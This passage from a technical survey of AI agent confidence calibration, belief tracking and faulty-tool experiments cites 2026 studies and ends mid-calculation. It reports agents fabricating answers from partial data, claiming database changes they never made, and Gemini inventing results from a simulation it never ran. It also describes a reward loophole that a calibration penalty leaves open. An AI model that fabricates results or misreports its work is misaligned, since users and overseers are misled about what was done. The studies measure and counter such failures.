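Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use information from the whole run. They collect the token probabilities at every step and compute 48 features, such as how much confidence changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, and what it is at the beginning and the end. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that outputs a probability, then learns from finished runs which features go with success. The study covered six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o,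 and agents that call tools by writing Python code. Three of its eight benchmarks show the range of results:

| Benchmark | ECE: stated confidence | ECE: whole-run method | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: whole-run method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

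On the first two benchmarks, the method improved calibration and also made confidence better at separating right from wrong answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, it removed nearly all of the calibration error but barely improved that separation. The ECE of 0.031 also deserves some caution, because another LLM judged which answers were correct and disagreed with human experts in 5–10% of the cases the researchers checked, a larger discrepancy than the ECE itself.

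The correction may not carry over to a different task. A version that Zhang and colleagues trained on SimpleQA had a slightly lower ECE on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself (0.070 versus 0.082). On GPQA, however, its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a version trained on GPQA. A version trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. Training on seven benchmarks together gave the best ECE on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that the training did not include. The ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for training on GAIA itself. Training on GAIA still gave a better Brier score and AUROC.

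A developer can instead change the model itself. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward for being right and a penalty for miscalibration. One version of the reward is

R = y − w × (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence and w is the weight on calibration. With w = 1, a wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0, and so does a correct answer with a confidence of zero. An agent can therefore avoid any penalty by giving wrong answers and stating no confidence in them. To close this loophole, the researchers designed a reward under which every correct answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. The results for the 3B model on SimpleQA-verified, which it had not seen in training, were:

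| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Calibration penalty, w = 1 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Calibration penalty, w = 1/3 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Separate ranges for right and wrong answers | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

With w = 1, the agent had almost perfect confidence scores but answered far fewer questions correctly. The reward with separate ranges cut the ECE by 68% without reducing accuracy, and AUROC also improved, so the reward did more than lower every score. An average error of 19 points is still much too large for a decision that depends on the difference between 0.95 and 0.99. The largest model in these experiments had seven billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the far larger models in commercial agents.

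All of these corrections adjust the model's confidence based on its past accuracy. They can account for the average effect of tool errors if the training cases included such errors, but they will be wrong if a tool later becomes less reliable. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) also notes that studies of search agents have mostly examined stated confidence, whereas some systems use token probabilities to choose among answers, and these probabilities need to be tested separately.

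Verifying a very high confidence takes many cases. Suppose an agent states 0.99 confidence that each deletion is correct, but its true error rate is 5%. An operator who checks 20 deletions has a 36% chance of finding no mistakes. If the 0.99 were accurate, 100 deletions would contain one mistake on average, and an operator who checks 100 of this agent's deletions still has a 4% chance of finding one or none.

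## Experiments on whether agents can keep a belief

An agent that can state a reasonable confidence in one answer still has to carry its belief from step to step and revise it after each tool output. Developers have tried three designs. In the first, a program outside the model computes the belief with Bayes' rule and shows the model only the result. In the second, the model writes down its own belief in words and rewrites it at each step. In the third, which most LLM agents use, the agent keeps no separate belief and the model reads the whole history before each action. Several studies from 2026 tested these designs in games and simulations where the researchers knew the true state.

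### The case for each design

A filter outside the model does its arithmetic exactly and doesn't lose early outputs. Once a program has sorted a reply into a category, the reply's wording has no effect on the filter. The operator can read the probabilities at every step and see whether a bad action came from a wrong belief or from a poor choice given a correct one. But someone has to list the possible states and supply the probabilities of outputs and state changes.

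An agent that writes its belief in words can describe things for which nobody has defined a variable. While searching a house, for example, it can write that the key is probably in the kitchen. *Agent-BRACE* also argues for written beliefs because they stay about the same length, while the history grows with every step. However, the probabilities in a written belief may not obey Bayes' rule, and the agent loses any detail the model drops from the text.

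One argument against keeping a separate belief is that the history already determines it. *Belief-State Engine* acknowledges that a model that reads the full history therefore has at least as much information as one that sees only the belief. A capable model could work out the probabilities whenever it needs them. It could also return to a detail that seemed unimportant earlier, such as a court order to keep a record, which a filter with only the states "stale" and "live" would have ignored. However, the model has to repeat the whole inference at every step, from an ever longer text, and may reach a different answer each time.

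### A filter outside the model

The program in *Belief-State Engine* (September 2026) applies the prediction and correction steps after each action. It then writes the new probabilities and a fixed task description into a fresh prompt, and the model replies with one action. The prompt excludes earlier outputs and the model's earlier reasoning. If the program can't read the reply, it prompts the model once more and then takes a default action.

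The paper's main theorem applies to any policy that depends on the history only through the belief. With a correct filter, such a policy earns exactly what it would earn in the belief MDP, provided the model never sees the raw history. The theorem does not guarantee that the model will choose well, because it also applies to a model that takes the same action whatever the belief. The researchers planned a test in which the prompt would also include the last five actions and outputs, but did not run it, so their results do not show whether hiding the history helps in practice.

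They tested the design on the Tiger task, a standard small POMDP. A tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other, with equal probability. Listening costs 1 and gives the tiger's correct side 85% of the time. Opening the treasure door earns 10, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. If p is the probability that a door is safe, opening it is worth

10p − 100(1 − p)

After one report, p is 0.85 and opening is worth −6.5, so the agent should listen again. After two matching reports, p is 0.970 and opening is worth 6.7. An agent that waits until one side is two reports ahead will choose correctly 97% of the time.

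All three agents in the test used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and played the same 40 episodes, each of which began with one report. One agent saw only the latest report, another kept a belief in words, and the third saw the filter's probabilities.

| What the model saw | Successful episodes | Average return (95% interval) | Average times it listened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 32 of 40 (80%) | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) | 0 |
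| Its own written belief | 32 of 40 (80%) | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) | 0 |
| Probabilities from the filter | 38 of 40 (95%) | 3.1 (−4.4 to 8.2) | 1.45 |

The agent with the filter behaved sensibly. It listened about as often as if it had waited for a lead of two reports, which would have taken about 1.7 further listens on average. The other two agents opened a door at once in every episode. When the researchers removed the filter's correction step, so that reports no longer changed the belief, the agent succeeded in one of 25 episodes and ran out of time listening in 23. Its choices therefore depended on the probabilities it received.

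*Belief-State Engine* attributes the difference between the agents to the probabilistic form of the belief. But the printed prompts for the other two agents don't include the sensor's 85% accuracy, which the filter used to compute its probabilities. A model that doesn't know how often a report is wrong has little reason to request a second one. The filter gave its agent extra information as well as a different format, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It also didn't include an agent that read the full history, so it didn't test the third design.

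The scores for the written beliefs are doubtful too. Their average Brier score and entropy are exactly those of a belief that gives each door a 50% chance at every step. The scoring rules assign 50/50 to any belief the program can't parse, so these figures may reflect parsing failures more than what the agent wrote.

A second run of the same configuration succeeded in 21 of 25 episodes (84%), with an average return of −9.2. It repeated episodes from the main run, in which the agent had failed at most twice. The researchers attribute the additional failures to GPT-4o giving different replies to the same prompt. With so few episodes, the true success rate could be only slightly above the other agents' 80%. The interval for the filter agent's return runs from −4.4 to 8.2, which includes zero, although the researchers describe it as the only interval that excludes zero.

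The abstract describes six baselines, ten ablations (tests that remove or change one part of the system) and a replication on an openly available model. The researchers ran two baselines, three ablations and no replication. They acknowledge this in the body of the paper and explain that the full plan would have needed about 100,000 paid model calls.

The other task was a simulated attack on a network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, giving 64 possible states. Each scan subtracts 0.5 from the return, a successful attack adds 20 and a failed one subtracts 5. The average return was −5.4 for the agent with only the latest scan, −2.8 for the one with the filter and 7.9 for the one with a written belief. The intervals overlap too much to show which agent is best. The filter's beliefs had the worst average Brier score of the three, but each agent chose its own scans, so the scores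 also depend on how much evidence each one gathered.

The researchers also compared how the agents acted on pairs of histories that led to the same correct belief. The agent with the written belief varied its actions more than the agent with the filter, as the theory predicts. But the agent with only the latest scan was at least as consistent as the one with the filter, so consistency alone doesn't make an agent good. The simulation was also incomplete. No action changed the state of a machine, and the planned links between machines had no effect, so the prediction step left the belief unchanged.

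### A belief written in words

*Agent-BRACE* (May 2026) trains a small model to write better beliefs. Each belief is a list of short claims about the agent's surroundings, such as where an object is, each labeled confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. At each step, this model reads the goal, its previous list and the new observation, and writes a new list. A second model then chooses an action based on the goal, the new list and the latest observation, without the earlier history.

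The belief model first learns the format from examples that GPT-5.4 mini wrote. Both models then learn together by reinforcement learning. The action model earns a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. The reward for the belief model is

R = f × (t + c + d + s) / 4

where f is 0 if the format is invalid, which cancels the whole reward. The other terms reward updates that follow logically from the new observation (t), claims that match the true state (c), use of the full range of labels (d) and success in the task (s). A larger model judges t and c. The reward for variety is meant to stop the model from labelling everything as confirmed, but it could also encourage the model to vary its labels when the evidence is clear.

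The researchers trained the models on Quest, a text game about moving through rooms and handling objects. They tested the models on Quest and two other games, Treasure and Cooking. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Method | 3B model: average of three games | 3B model: Cooking | 4B model: average of three games | 4B model: Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without training | 4.7 | 2.5 | 65.3 | 69.5 |
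| Plain reinforcement learning, full history | 58.3 | 51.5 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| PABU | 59.5 | 33.0 | 62.7 | 32.5 |
| *Agent-BRACE* | 72.8 | 58.5 | 79.3 | 69.0 |

PABU (progress-aware belief update) is another 2026 method. It summarises the agent's progress on its task and keeps only selected actions and observations. It beat plain reinforcement learning on Quest with both models, winning 73.0% and 82.2% of games, but did badly on Cooking. *Agent-BRACE* suggests this is because progress in Cooking does not follow a steady sequence. These figures come from a paper that proposes a competing method and uses PABU as a baseline.

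With the 4B model, the written belief scored 6.5 percentage points below plain reinforcement learning on Cooking, and no better than the untrained model. Its average lead over plain reinforcement learning was 14.5 points with the 3B model but only 5.3 with the 4B model. Some of the lead may come from the shorter prompt, because the full history eventually exceeded the models' context limit. On ALFWorld, the household simulation, the method succeeded on 30.7% of tasks, compared with 27.9% for plain reinforcement learning, but took about twice as many steps.

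In an ablation, training only the action model and leaving the belief model fixed lowered average success to 51.3% for the 3B model and 56.7% for the 4B model. When a fixed model wrote an ordinary summary without labels instead, success fell further, to 39.4% and 45.3%. The labels and list format together therefore seem to add 11 or 12 points when the belief model is fixed, and training the two models together adds about twice as much. With only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", full training reached 68.3% and 65.3%.

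The 4B model also depended on help specific to the games. Without the GPT-5.4 mini examples and the prompt that set out what the belief should cover, its average fell to 69.3%, below plain reinforcement learning. A developer applying the method to another kind of task may therefore have to prepare examples and decide in advance which facts the agent should track.

The researchers also measured calibration on Quest with the 4B model. They converted each label into a probability and compared it with a larger model's judgement of whether the claim was true. The Brier score fell from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 by step 14, while the share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52%. Both scores are worse than 0.25, the score for giving every claim a 50% chance, although the paper states that the score stayed below 0.25.

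Part of the poor score may come from the conversion, which gives "unknown" a probability of about 0, the same as a claim that is almost certainly false. A true claim labeled "unknown" therefore adds about 1 to the total before averaging, compared with 0.25 if "unknown" meant 50%. The improvement during an episode could then partly reflect fewer "unknown" labels. Either way, a planner couldn't safely use these numbers in a risk penalty without first checking what each label means in practice.

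### Working out the belief from the full record

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) provides the best evidence that a capable model may not need a separate filter. Models received all the evidence so far and had to state the resulting probabilities. The researchers varied whether the models could run code and whether they could use their reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its working before it answers.

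ProteinWorld is a game in which a model identifies an invented protein by choosing experiments. Because the names and numbers are new in each game, the model can't have learned the answer in training. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and the exact distribution of results for every protein. In the simple version, a formula gives the correct belief, but the hard version has no such formula, so a program estimates the belief by random sampling. Each model played 40 games, each with eight possible proteins and up to six experiments.

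In the simple version, all five models tested without reasoning ended up giving the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian player did. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the correct probabilities when they used it, however many experiments they had seen. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, also matched the ideal player in choosing experiments and finding the answer.

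In one example, a single result left two of four proteins plausible, with correct probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma gave 0.643 and 0.357, which ranked the two correctly but made the less likely protein about eleven times too probable. With reasoning, it gave the correct probabilities to three decimal places, then often used thousands of tokens checking them.

The hard version exposed a different problem. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, one example with four proteins:

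| Protein | Correct belief | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning only, Gemini correctly concluded that it needed random sampling, described doing it, and reported results from a simulation it had never run. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it simplified the problem and ruled out two proteins that had a combined 42% chance of being the right answer. With access to Python, Gemini ran a correct sampling program that it had written and got close to the right answer. Gemma recognised that it couldn't run code and did not invent results.

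The success with code blurs the distinction between using a filter outside the model and keeping no separate belief. As with a filter, an ordinary program outside the model did the calculation, but the model wrote that program when it needed one, so no developer had to build a filter beforehand.

Filbry and colleagues also used the game of 20 Questions, with 40 possible animals. They tested whether a model's final probabilities followed from its own answers about single animals and questions, whether or not those answers were true. Reasoning again helped, and Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. They then compared three reasoning models with and without BED-LLM, a framework that asks a model only small questions and combines the answers in a separate program. Without BED-LLM, the models guessed the animal about as often, but their prompt told them to list possible animals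 and calculate how informative each question would be. The result shows that these models can rebuild a belief from the history when asked to, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

Other results from the same study still support storing a belief. When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate chats, models broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini, for example, put the chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 at 35%, and the chance of no such action at 88%. When the researchers asked the same questions in one chat, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. An agent that splits its work among separate model calls may therefore act on contradictory beliefs unless it passes a record between those calls. For this reason, and so that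 people can inspect the belief, Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit belief and letting the model update it.

### When an agent ignores what it has just read

An agent may not use evidence even when it is in the prompt. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads that a knife is on the countertop and then writes that it still needs to find a knife. They collected 100 such cases from ALFWorld, using agents trained on examples or by reinforcement learning, and tried to find out when the belief went wrong.

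To do this, they added a yes-or-no question about the missed fact to the agent's history and compared the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" as its next word. Some questions attract a "yes" whatever the evidence, so the researchers subtracted the same difference without any history:

β = [yes(h, q) − no(h, q)] − [yes(∅, q) − no(∅, q)]

Here q is the question, h is the history, ∅ is an empty history, and "yes" and "no" stand for the model's scores for those words. If the score for "yes" is higher than the score for "no" by 2 with the history and by 0.5 without it, β is 1.5, which means the history has made "yes" more likely.

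The agents were close to undecided before they acted. After acting, but before receiving a reply, they leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. The reply moved them slightly in the right direction, but on average they still leaned the wrong way. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. In Bayesian terms, the agents overestimated the effect of their action in the prediction step and gave too little weight to the evidence in the correction step. The researchers chose these cases because the agents had ignored the reply, so a wrong belief at the end was expected. It is more informative that the wrong belief appeared before the reply.

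Adding a description of the true state to the history corrected the agents' beliefs, and the agents completed many more tasks. This supports the idea that wrong beliefs caused the failures. But the description may also have contained facts the agents had not yet observed, which could have helped on their own.

Wang and colleagues then changed the agents' routine. At each step, the agent writes what it expects its last action to have done, compares this with the reply and rewrites a short description of its surroundings, which contains no probabilities. The table gives success rates in percent on tasks not seen in training, without and with this routine. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation of science tasks.

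| Model and method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no written reasoning | 42.3 → 47.6 | 46.0 → 52.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct | 47.6 → 49.8 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on examples | 50.7 → 56.7 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning | 70.8 → 79.1 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

The routine helped most with the small trained model on ScienceWorld. It added only two or three points for DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, when it already reasoned in writing before each action. Since the written description had no probabilities, these gains must come from other parts of the routine, such as the explicit comparison or the regular rewriting. In the paper's formulas, the model can already see the reply when it writes what it expected, so the expectation may not be a genuine prediction.

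### How far the dispute is settled

The results so far suggest that an explicit belief helps weaker models more. *Agent-BRACE* had a smaller advantage over plain reinforcement learning with the stronger of its two models. Wang and colleagues' routine added little to a large model that already reasoned, and BED-LLM did not consistently help the reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested. The trend is tentative because these comparisons use different tasks and few models.

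None of the studies makes the comparison that would best settle the question. That comparison would use the same strong reasoning model for every agent and tell each agent how reliable its tools are. One agent would read the full history, one would keep a written belief, and one would receive probabilities from a filter. The tasks would need to run for hundreds of steps, because rereading the history takes the most compute in long tasks and a written belief has the most chances to lose information.

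For now, the choice between a filter and a reasoning model depends on what the developer knows. If there are few states and the error rates are known, as they might be for a status tool that a company has tested, a filter takes little compute and an operator can check it. In an open-ended task, a reasoning model with access to code can work from the record if it stores its conclusions where later calls can read them.

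### From games to real tools

When researchers know the true state of a game, they can check the agent's belief at every step, which they can seldom do with an agent at work. They can also repeat an episode from the same starting point with one part of the agent changed. An agent that overlooks a knife mentioned in a plain sentence of a game is unlikely to do better with a long, ambiguous reply from a database.

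Success is harder to interpret because the tasks leave out much of the difficulty of using real tools. In the text games and ALFWorld, the agent's main problem is that it hasn't seen everything yet, since the observations aren't designed to mislead it. The Tiger task and ProteinWorld have noisy observations, but the filter or the model receives the exact probabilities of each result, which developers rarely have for real tools.

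A small change to the Tiger task shows how much this matters. Suppose that half the time the second report merely repeats the first, as a second query might if it read the same lagging copy of a database. After two matching reports, a filter that assumes independent reports would calculate a 97.0% chance that the door is safe, which implies an expected gain of 6.7 from opening it. The correct probability is 90.1%, and opening the door loses 0.9 on average. The agent would have followed its belief perfectly, and its score in the original game would not have revealed this problem.

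## Experiments with faulty tools and with several tools

Unlike in the games described above, the error rates of real tools are seldom known, and a false reply usually comes without a warning. Researchers study this through fault injection, in which they corrupt a tool's output and compare the agent's behavior with its behavior on the same task when the tool works. In experiments from 2026, agents seldom gave a false answer after a visible error, but often did after a false or incomplete output that looked normal. Using several tools adds problems because their errors can share a cause, change over time or pass from one call to the next.

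### How researchers inject faults

*ToolRobustBench* (2026) introduces faults into the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output or the conditions under which the call runs. In the last two cases, the model makes its call before it receives the altered reply, so researchers can score the call and the model's reaction to the reply separately.

An injected fault also has to reach the agent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), timeouts and corrupted outputs took effect in 99% and 97% of trials. Removing a particular tool took effect in only 71% of trials, and changing its format in 74%, because these faults do nothing unless the agent calls that tool. Counting trials where the fault never took effect as successes makes agents look more robust than they are. The paper also distinguishes faults that an agent can read, such as a timeout error, from faults that it must infer.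 A corrupted output must be inferred because it has the same type as the correct one, such as a wrong number in place of the right one.

An early experiment, *Tools Fail* (2024), gave models a broken calculator. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than with no tool, because they tended to copy the wrong result and invent a justification for it. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 withstood one kind of error, a reversed sign, much better than the others.

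### How often false outputs reach the final answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with a web search, a code executor and a sub-agent (a second LLM that summarised documents). They changed only the part of each output that mattered for the answer. In search results, they replaced the right answer with a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as the name of a former German chancellor. In summaries, they replaced one main claim with a false one. They multiplied or divided the code executor's numbers by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

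The adoption rate is how often false content reached the agent's final answer when the agent had received it. The override rate is the same measure for only the questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
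| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents also accepted some absurd outputs. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents repeated it 12.6% of the time. They adopted 24.5% of the code executor's results that were wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101.

On a subset of the search questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did somewhat better but still adopted about half of the plausible false answers. Their override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%. On a harder task, in which a sub-agent read long documents and reported on them, the override rate was 91.9%. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

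### How much of this trust is reasonable

An agent that defers to a tool is not always making a mistake. Suppose a model gets a calculation right 90% of the time unaided and expects a code executor to be right 99.9% of the time. If they disagree, the odds that the model is the one in error are

(0.1 × 0.999) / (0.9 × 0.001) = 111 to 1

so the agent should use the executor's number. The search test also made deference more reasonable than it would usually be. The researchers rewrote every relevant result to give the same false answer, so the agent saw what looked like agreement among several websites. On questions whose answers change, it might also have suspected that its own memory was out of date.

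Other behavior is harder to defend. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when these came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. Yang and colleagues note that the two conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the agent had access to a tool, but the models could evidently reject many of these numbers. Two Qwen models wrote out their full reasoning. In 88% to 96% of the runs in which they adopted a false number from the executor, they mentioned a conflict in that reasoning, and in 64% to 73% they even wrote the correct value. Yet across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user.

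Naturally occurring errors may be less persuasive than ones that researchers design to be plausible. *ToolGate* (2026) examined the ordinary mistakes of image-analysis tools and found that a wrong output overturned a correct answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This figure is approximate because an automatic annotator judged which outputs were wrong. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that tools help most when the model's own answer has weak support and do most damage when the model's answer already has stronger support than the tool's. Its proposed method, CASE, keeps the model's answer when the tool's evidence is more likely to harm than help. This is close to applying Bayes' rule if the estimates of both kinds of support are accurate.

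### What instructions, labels and training changed

Yang and colleagues tested three additional instructions on six models. One told the agent to compare outputs with what it already knew, one to verify conflicting outputs with more tool calls, and one to report any conflict to the user. Each cell in the table gives the results for search, the sub-agent and the code executor, in that order.

| Instruction | Adoption of false outputs (%) | Accuracy with correct outputs (%) |
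|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4, 39.0, 40.2 | 94.2, 68.1, 99.8 |
| Compare | 67.6, 29.3, 31.2 | 90.9, 63.7, 100.0 |
| Verify | 70.0, 35.2, 30.4 | 94.2, 69.9, 99.9 |
| Disclose | 72.0, 38.0, 38.6 | 93.3, 66.4, 99.9 |

Comparison reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject some correct outputs. Verification caused almost no such rejections, which is why Yang and colleagues recommend it. But agents told to verify still passed along 70% of the false search answers.

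The researchers also attached reliability labels to the false search results and told the agents to take them into account. A "Low" label reduced average adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, while "High" left it at 74.9%. Numerical labels had even less effect. Agents adopted 71.5% of the answers labeled 0.10 and 73.7% of those labeled 0.95, though a Bayesian agent would treat the two very differently. Stating a tool's reliability in the prompt is therefore not enough to make an agent account for it. This supports computing the belief in a separate program, at least for models like these.

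Training helped little. The most effective method showed three open models pairs of responses to a false output and rewarded the response that resisted it. Adoption of false outputs fell in all three models, but by at most 4.7 percentage points, and the model that improved most also lost 1.7 points of accuracy with correct outputs. A probe of the models' internal activations could tell false code outputs from correct ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. The probe may partly have detected a superficial difference, since multiplying a whole number by a random factor usually gives a long decimal. But the result suggests that the activations contain some of the information an agent needs to reject a false number, even when the agent accepts that number.

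### One false output among honest ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports much better results. The researchers took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. They replaced one tool output on which the answer depended, then let the agent continue with unaltered tool outputs. Across 3,175 runs with three models, agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of judged cases. GPT-4.1 recovered 94–98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 71–78%.

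The HotpotQA study's results differ from Yang and colleagues' largely because the experiments were designed differently. In the HotpotQA study, the agent could find the truth by making another call, whereas in Yang and colleagues' search test every further search returned the same false answer. The HotpotQA study also used only runs in which the agent had already succeeded, which excluded questions it found too hard.

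In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually missed fluent false statements. Failing to acknowledge an error does not harm a user who only wants the answer, but an agent that keeps a belief about how reliable its tools are has reason to trust a tool less after each error it detects. If it works around a false output without acknowledging the error, it may trust the same tool just as much when consulting it before deleting something.

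### Incomplete data

A tool can also mislead by returning too little. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built 30 tasks with real files and databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. Four agents, using Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with faults. Another model compared each final answer with the truth and classified it as correct, as a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact) or as an honest failure. The results for six of the faults were:

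| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run with partial data, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates the problem, because this fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, for instance when the result had only one row.

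To check whether the content of the output caused the fabrication, the researchers kept the faulty call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a statement that the data were unavailable. The paper concludes that the type of fault matters more than the model. In its data, the type of fault does explain more of the variation in fabrication, but only about 6%, compared with about 4% for the model. The models also differed greatly, with DeepSeek-V4 fabricating answers in 5.5% of all faulty runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%.

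The researchers' main remedy is a monitor that checks the agent's work. Ordinary code extracts the main values from the final answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. It also recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent received. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches for problems after an error and checks that the answer addresses the original question. With the monitor, the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of this gain may come from the stronger model's help, but the final check also worked without it. When code alone checked the final answers and Sonnet still supervised the steps, 54.7% of answers were correct and 13.4% were fabrications.

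The monitor helped least with partial data, where the agents needed it most, lowering fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs, because it starts after an error and a truncated table produces none. A total computed from half the rows also agrees with those rows, so checking it against them would not reveal the missing ones. An instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication after visible errors but not with partial data, where fabrication went from 38% to 40%. Written reasoning gave some protection, since fabrication with partial data rose from 38% to 52% when the researchers removed it.

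A truncated table looks much like a complete but smaller one, so the output alone provides little evidence of the fault. Agents rarely repeated the call, and in this test a repeat would have returned degraded data again. A separate row count would be more informative, but the study did not test one.

### A successful call and a wrong record

Even with tools that report accurately, a run that looks successful can leave the database wrong. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a travel agent that tells a customer it has added a request for a quiet room, although the field in the booking is still empty. ThinkingBox is a test environment that checks the database after each run against the required result. It accepts any sequence of calls that produces this result without unwanted changes.

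*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking and staff support, with 20 attempts per task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks on all 20 attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded in nearly as many attempts, 65.4%, but according to Microsoft it completed only 25.3% of tasks every time. If each of Claude's attempts had an independent 66.5% chance of success whatever the task, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be about 0.03%. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that knew which tasks these were could ask for help with them, but its average success rate does not identify them.

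The database errors mostly began with failures that the agent could see. On average across 14 models, 79.9% of failed runs involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had succeeded. In only 10.3% of failed runs, the agent made a successful call that changed the wrong record or entered the wrong value. This share was 2% for Claude Opus 5 and 28% for o3-pro, an older model. Li and colleagues used each run's log to assign it to one main category, so the categories describe the failures but do not establish their causes. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) reports similar cases from another test of office work, including an agent that claimed to have reassigned a task but had not changed the record.

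Microsoft recommends that agents interpret every tool result, change the plan after a failed action and verify the state before reporting success. Neither account tests this advice separately. However, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning, using the database checks as its reward. Its success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. This shows that feedback on the actual outcome can improve an agent, but it doesn't show whether the trained agent verified its work more often.

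### Two tools that share a source

When a task needs several tools, one false output is enough to make the answer wrong. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 tasks in which the agent had to find a fact, through search or a sub-agent, and use it in a calculation. Accuracy was above 98% with correct outputs but fell to between 19.8% and 26.2% when both tools were wrong. The agents adopted each tool's false output about half the time or slightly more often. If they had accepted or rejected the two outputs independently, they would have avoided both errors in about 18% to 23% of tasks, which is close to the measured accuracy.

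In these tasks, each tool supplied a different part of the answer. When two tools report on the same fact, their agreement may give the agent false confidence. Suppose that in the deletion scenario the agent consults the status tool and then a billing tool with the same error rates, and both tools read the same cached copy of the database. After the first "stale" report, the probability that the record is stale is 0.947. Because of the shared copy, the billing tool also returns "stale", which adds no evidence. An agent that assumes independent errors raises its belief to 0.988, although the correct probability is still 0.947.

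The risk penalty then works from the wrong figure. With a benefit of 10, a harm of 100, a check that costs 1 and λ = 5, the agent values the plan "check, then delete only if the check returns 'stale'" at

7.53 − 5 × 1.05 = 2.3

Since the second report always repeats the first, the agent in fact always deletes, and the plan is worth

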